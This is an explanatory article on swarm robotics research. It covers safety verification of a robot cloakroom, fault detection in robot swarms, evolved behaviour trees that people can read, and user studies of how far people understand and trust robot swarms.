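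The 73-second figure is approximate because the cameras could lose a robot when it drove under a carrier. In the worst trial, they recorded positions only 79% of the time, and the longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds. These gaps do not cast much doubt on the violation itself.

*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of reality gap, which need different remedies. A dynamics gap means that objects move differently in the simulator and in the world. A distribution gap means that the simulation leaves out situations the robot will meet. An objective gap means that the simulator counts as a success something that would be a failure in reality. The 2024 study was a limited test for distribution gaps, because the team had arranged the physical arena to match the simulated one. A real cloakroom would add children, dropped scarves and a queue at closing time, creating a large distribution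 gap that simulating friction more accurately would not reduce.

*Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) recommends keeping simulators simple and closing the gap between simulation and reality only where necessary. It says engineers usually respond to a gap by making the simulator more realistic or improving the robot. The cloakroom gives the paper's recommendation some support, because the simplest simulation was enough to show that the design needed changing. The team would need better evidence to show that a new design is safe.

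### Repairs, and the lack of a retest

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose putting a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit and programming the robots to stay away from it. They would also spread the robots out to prevent clusters, and add random time limits to the avoidance states so that robots do not keep dodging each other. The first version of the simple simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers had already added one after the verification engineers asked for it.

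The beacon is a sensible idea, but it could lose power in a fire, or a robot with a communication fault might not detect it. If the robots avoid both the red and amber zones, they also lose almost a quarter of the floor, which could crowd them elsewhere and make the limit on stationary robots harder to meet. The team would therefore have to recheck every requirement, and it says it would apply the same methods to an improved swarm.

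There is little sign that this has happened. When the IEEE, an engineering association, published the study in its conference proceedings in August 2025, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* still listed the same four levels of modelling and testing. The recent publications on Hauert's University of Bristol page include no test of a repaired cloakroom swarm.

A retest would also need many more physical trials. Five were enough for the original result, because a single violation shows that a swarm breaks a rule that applies "at any time", but they would be far too few to show that a repair had worked. A swarm with a 45% chance of breaking the rule in each trial would still pass five trials about one time in 20. To rule out a violation rate above 1% with the same confidence, the team would need about 300 trials in a row without a violation, or roughly 17 hours of running time plus set-up. Abeywickrama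 and colleagues say that the cost of physical tests made a large number of them infeasible.

Physical testing is often scarce in swarm robotics research. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 papers on new methods for controlling, verifying or managing swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiments. Its team made 140 outdoor drone flights, so larger physical studies are possible, at least for some kinds of robot.

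### Robots that notice their own faults

The cloakroom trials did not deliberately introduce faults, although many of the AERoS requirements are about what happens when robots break down. One example is that if half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%.

In *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, Lee, Milner and Hauert (2022) looked for onboard measurements that a robot could use to recognise its own faults. They compared simulated faulty and healthy robots and scored each measurement from 0 to 1 by how well it distinguished the two. *Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution* (Lee and Hauert, 2023) reproduces the scores. Speed scored 1.00 for detecting a robot that could not move, but 0.02 for detecting one whose cameras had failed. The number of objects the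 robot could detect around it scored 0.91 for the camera fault. Each fault shows up in a different combination of measurements, so a robot needs several.

The hardest fault to detect was a robot moving at half speed, for which no measurement scored above 0.19. Missing this fault may matter less because slow robots were still useful. In simulations with ten robots in a warehouse, Lee and Hauert tried six responses to faults, including removing or freezing the faulty robots. For half-speed robots, every response made the swarm deliver fewer boxes than doing nothing, with scores between −0.22 and −0.32 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

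However, Lee and Hauert measured deliveries, not safety. A slow robot might carry plenty of coats but take too long to clear a fire exit, so a cloakroom might have to remove it anyway. The responses did little for the other faults either, and no score was higher than 0.07. Lee and Hauert planned to evolve a small neural network that would choose a response from the robot's own measurements, but the 2023 paper doesn't include that experiment.

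Other researchers have robots check each other. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), a robot compares the data it receives from a neighbour with data that reaches it by backup routes, and looks for a fault when the two differ. This could catch a robot that passes on false information without detecting the error. But the backup routes lead to a leader robot, so the method reduces the independence from leaders that Hauert values in swarms.

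Hauert's group has continued to work on the warehouse problem. The title of her recent paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of a Fault-Robust Controller in an Intralogistics Robot Swarm* suggests a move from detecting faults to training robots to work despite them.

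## Making swarms understandable to engineers and users

Engineers who train or evolve a robot's controller, the program that decides what the robot does next, often cannot understand how it makes those decisions. For example, a neural network may steer a robot well, but engineers may have no way to find out why the robot turned left. Jones (2020) describes this as a problem for both safety and explanation in *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, a doctoral thesis that Hauert co-supervised.

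The main experiment behind the thesis had already appeared in a journal. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield, Hauert and a fourth colleague had nine small wheeled robots evolve controllers that people can read. The robots had to push a blue plastic frisbee in one direction across a 2 by 1.5 metre arena.

### How a behaviour tree works

Each controller was a behaviour tree, a format that game developers often use for characters no player controls. The nodes at the ends of the branches either check a condition, such as whether the camera detects something blue, or carry out an action, such as turning. The nodes above them determine which of these the controller reaches. Ten times a second, the controller works down the tree from the top. Each node it reaches returns success, failure or "running", meaning an action needs more time.

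A sequence node runs its branches from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if every branch succeeds, so it suits instructions like "if you see a coat, fetch it". A selection node runs its branches in the same order but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running, so it suits a list of options in order of priority.

As an invented example, a cloakroom robot might have a selection node with three branches:

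1. A sequence: is an obstacle close? Turn away from it.
2. A sequence: is a coat carrier in view? Drive towards it.
3. Wander.

If nothing is close, the first sequence fails its check and the robot tries the second. If the robot sees a carrier, it drives towards the carrier and doesn't reach the wandering branch. When a visitor steps in front of the robot, the first branch takes over at the next check, even if the carrier is still in view. Anyone who can read the tree can see that avoiding people comes before collecting coats, and an engineer could change that by swapping two branches. In a neural network, the same priority would depend on many numbers at once.

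### Evolution on board the robots

Swarm engineers usually evolve controllers in simulation on an outside computer and then copy them to the robots. Some instead test each candidate on physical robots, but this can take days, and a bad controller could damage a robot. Jones and colleagues gave each robot a computer powerful enough to run several hundred simulations of the whole swarm at once.

Each robot began with 256 random trees and tested each one in a 60-second simulation. It kept the best 64 and replaced about a quarter of the rest. Some replacements were random, and others combined parts of two successful trees, with small random changes. Combining parts works well with behaviour trees because any branch is also a complete tree, so the robot can move it elsewhere and still have a working program. After each round, the robot broadcast its best tree, which the other robots could use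 to replace one of their weakest.

Every two minutes, each robot loaded its best tree and used it on the real frisbee while evolution continued in the background. A 16-minute run allowed seven changes of controller.

The basic score for a tree was:

score = distance the frisbee moved in the wanted direction ÷ (time × maximum robot speed)

If the frisbee moves 0.78 metres the right way in 60 seconds and the robots' maximum speed is 0.13 metres per second, the score is 0.78 ÷ (60 × 0.13), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean the frisbee travelled at a robot's top speed the whole time, and a negative score means it went the wrong way. During evolution, the team also subtracted 1 if the frisbee did not move at all, so that robots bumping into it by accident would do better than robots standing still. Very large trees lost part of their score.

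To reduce the reality gap, the team matched the simulator's friction and collisions to recordings of real robots and added ten times the real robots' motion noise. It also placed the same collision-avoidance branch above every evolved tree. This is useful for safety because engineers can put their own rule above whatever evolves, and evolution cannot remove it.

Over 20 runs, the average simulated score at the end was 0.21. The physical swarm's average rose from 0.004 in its first two minutes with evolved controllers to 0.085 in its last two. These final averages correspond to about 1.6 metres a minute in simulation and 0.7 metres a minute in reality. The physical results varied widely. In the last two minutes, 11 of the 20 runs scored above 0.1 and the best reached 0.24, but in four runs the frisbee went backwards.

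Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between simulation and reality in only two runs, and attribute the other differences to sampling error. But the physical robots scored lower than the simulated ones in 19 of the 20 runs, which is hard to put down to chance alone. In the thesis, Jones examines another possible cause, that the physical robots were running a mixture of different trees. The robots also relied on external tracking cameras for their compass readings and their neighbours' positions.

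### Reading an evolved tree

Evolved trees accumulate parts that do nothing. For example, if the first branch of a sequence always fails, the robot never reaches the branches after it, so software can delete them. The team wrote rules like this to shorten trees without changing what the robot does. It checked the rules by simulating nine robots for 60 seconds with the original tree and again with the shortened one, then comparing every recorded position, sensor reading and motor command for differences that would have indicated a mistake.

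The team chose one tree to study closely. It came from the run with the highest simulated score and had spread to seven of the nine robots. Shortening reduced it from 134 nodes to 9, which left two rules below the collision avoidance:

- If the frisbee is not straight ahead, drive in an anticlockwise curve until it comes into view, then turn towards it.
- If the frisbee is straight ahead, push it only when facing roughly the wanted way. Otherwise, turn to face directly away from the wanted direction and stop.

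The second rule means that a robot on the wrong side of the frisbee does not push it back. This rule was harder to understand because it appears in the tree as a sum of direction vectors rather than a sentence. The team also found that a robot veers off course as it pushes, so a robot alone often moves the frisbee in a circle. Two robots pushing together correct each other's course, partly because each keeps turning to avoid the other.

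None of the nine nodes refers to cooperation. The team discovered it by simulating one robot and then two. In further simulations, the score rose faster than the number of robots up to a swarm of seven, which the team takes as evidence of emergent cooperation.

Understanding the tree also helped the team improve it. The researchers knew that a lone robot pushed badly, so they adjusted four numbers by hand. In simulation, a single robot's average score rose from 0.039 to 0.12, and the swarm's from 0.27 to 0.30. The swarm's improvement of about 10% could easily disappear on physical robots whose scores vary as much as these did.

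The experiment is good evidence that an expert can understand the rules of one evolved robot and use that knowledge. But the experts still needed simulations to see what two robots would do together, and the team did not test whether lay users could read the tree or predict the group's behaviour. In *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms* (2021), Hogg, Harvey, Hauert and colleagues later evolved readable strategies for people who supervise a swarm, and again studied the trees alongside simulations.

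### What experts would ask

People can answer only some of their questions about a swarm by reading its controller. For *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn asked 26 swarm experts what they would want to know. The experts read about a swarm of drones looking for survivors after a hurricane. In one case the swarm suddenly stopped on its way, and in another it missed some casualties. The experts suggested explanations for each failure and listed the questions they would ask to investigate it.

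| Subject | Explanations suggested | Questions asked | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among robots | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualties? |
| Route | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately do the robots exchange information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 | Why did this group of robots get this task? |
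| Design | 5 | 6 | How did the engineers choose the size of the swarm? |

A behaviour tree would be most useful for questions about design, which came up least often in the explanations. It could also show that a robot has stopped because it is avoiding an obstacle. But the most common subject was agreement among the robots, and an operator would need a record of what each robot detected and communicated to the others to answer those questions. The counts depend on the two failures in the questionnaire, so a different scenario might have produced a different ranking of subjects.

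The experts also said that reading an explanation takes time, which an operator may not have in an emergency, and that explanations can be wrong or out of date if some robots have lost contact. They said more robots make explanations more complicated, and one thought the burden could be extreme with 100 robots. Some experts suggested summaries, and Naiseh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which users preferred filtered explanations to a detailed one from every robot. The firefighters in the mutual-shaping studies similarly asked for short, relevant information.

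All 26 respondents worked on swarms, and most had no more than five years' experience. Naiseh and colleagues present their list as a starting point for studies with other people. This is sensible because people who don't work on swarms may ask different questions. Someone waiting for robots to bring their coat, for example, is unlikely to ask how many robots agreed on where it was.

### How movement affects trust

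Cloakroom visitors would see the robots move, but would probably never see a behaviour tree. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (Abu-Aisheh et al., 2025), with Hauert as the last of seven authors, reports the cloakroom trial with 20 novice users. The robots moved either in a grid-like pattern or in a more "organic" one that adapted as they went. The team controlled for the swarm's performance, so that neither style would simply work better, and used questionnaires and eye-tracking to study trust and perception.

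Although movement affected trust less than performance and reliability did, it changed how predictable the swarm seemed.

The team kept performance similar in both conditions, so comparing them can show how movement affected trust, but not how performance did. The conclusion about performance presumably rests on users' answers or on differences between individual trials. Researchers could test it better by deliberately making some swarms slower or less reliable. With only twenty trials, the team could also have missed a modest effect of movement on trust.

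Even so, the result is evidence against the simple idea that people trust what they can predict. Movement changed how predictable the swarm seemed but did not have a comparable effect on trust. Perhaps users cared whether the coat arrived, not which way the robots went. Users may also have felt that the swarm was predictable without being able to predict what it would do. To test whether they understood it, researchers could pause the swarm and ask them where the robots would go next.

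### Predictions for the operator

Another option is to make the prediction for the user. Abioye, William Hunt and colleagues tested this in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025) with 180 people who each managed simulated delivery drones. Participants had six minutes and £2,000 of pretend money to complete 40 deliveries, and could use three to ten drones. More drones worked faster but cost more. A central program assigned each free drone to the nearest delivery, so the drones were not a swarm in Hauert's traditional sense.

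Some participants saw an estimated completion time, the time by which the drones had a 99% probability of finishing. The software calculated it from the drones' current positions and battery levels with PRISM, the program that the Bristol team used to check the cloakroom. Other participants saw a fake estimate, a random time between 200 and 400 seconds in the future, no matter how many parcels were left.

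Each of the three experiments had 60 participants, who tried two of the conditions.

| Comparison | Finished in time | Finished in time at a cost of £1,800–£2,200 | Average cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate / accurate estimate | 29 / 46 | 19 / 35 | £52.85 / £52.83 |
| No estimate / random estimate | 25 / 46 | 19 / 25 | £51.46 / £54.40 |
| Random estimate / accurate estimate | 49 / 46 | 26 / 30 | £55.47 / £53.51 |

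Both the accurate and the random estimate helped many more people finish in time. The random estimate probably helped because the finish always seemed minutes away, which led people to add drones. They used an average of 6.45 drones with the random estimate and 5.57 with none, so they finished sooner but spent more. Compared with the random estimate, the accurate one made no significant difference to how fast people finished or how many deliveries they completed, but it saved them about £2 per delivery.

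These results are a warning for anyone testing explanations of swarms. If Abioye and colleagues had run only the first experiment and looked only at who finished, they might have concluded that the estimate's accuracy caused an effect that a fake estimate could also produce. Unlike the plain display, the displays with estimates also showed the price of adding a drone, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results.

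The study does not show whether better predictions lead to more trust, because the researchers discarded the results of its trust questionnaire after the answers failed a reliability test. In the experiment comparing the random estimate with no estimate, five of the 20 people who left comments complained that the estimate seemed wrong. Comments were optional, so it is unclear how many others noticed.

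### Trust and preference

The cloakroom trial appears to conflict with *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026), which found that people's impressions of a swarm predicted their preferences better than its performance did. Ninety people watched videos of ten simulated robots searching for a target area. The researchers created 125 versions of the swarm by varying the robots' speed, the distance between them and how long a robot that found the target spent telling its neighbours before going there. Each person rated 15 versions for warmth, competence and desirability as a team.

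People rated robots as warmer when the robots spent longer sharing the location, and as more competent when they spread out. Speed affected neither rating. With the other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in rated competence went with a 0.92 rise in the preference rating. The figure was 0.74 for warmth and only 0.12 for the time the swarm actually took.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because the competence question, which asked how "capable, effective, and intelligent" the robots were, partly measured how well people thought the swarm performed. In that respect, competence, the strongest predictor of preference, is consistent with the cloakroom trial. The same person also gave all three ratings, so a general liking for a swarm may have raised each of them, but it could not have changed the stopwatch times.

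In a second study, 16 people each controlled one of the ten robots. They gave the best-rated swarms lower scores than the observers had, and the worst-rated ones higher scores. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to taking part, but they had picked these swarms for their extreme ratings in the first study, so some movement towards the middle was likely anyway. They also asked these participants about joint effort instead of preference, so the finding about preference comes only from people who watched.

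Someone can prefer one swarm to another without trusting either, or trust a reliable swarm but find it unpleasant to work with. A cloakroom visitor might enjoy watching the friendlier robots but not trust them with an expensive coat. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) quotes a standard definition that ties trust to situations where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The observers had nothing to lose if the robots failed. To measure trust, researchers could give people something to lose, then record what they hand over, how often they check on the robots and when they step in.
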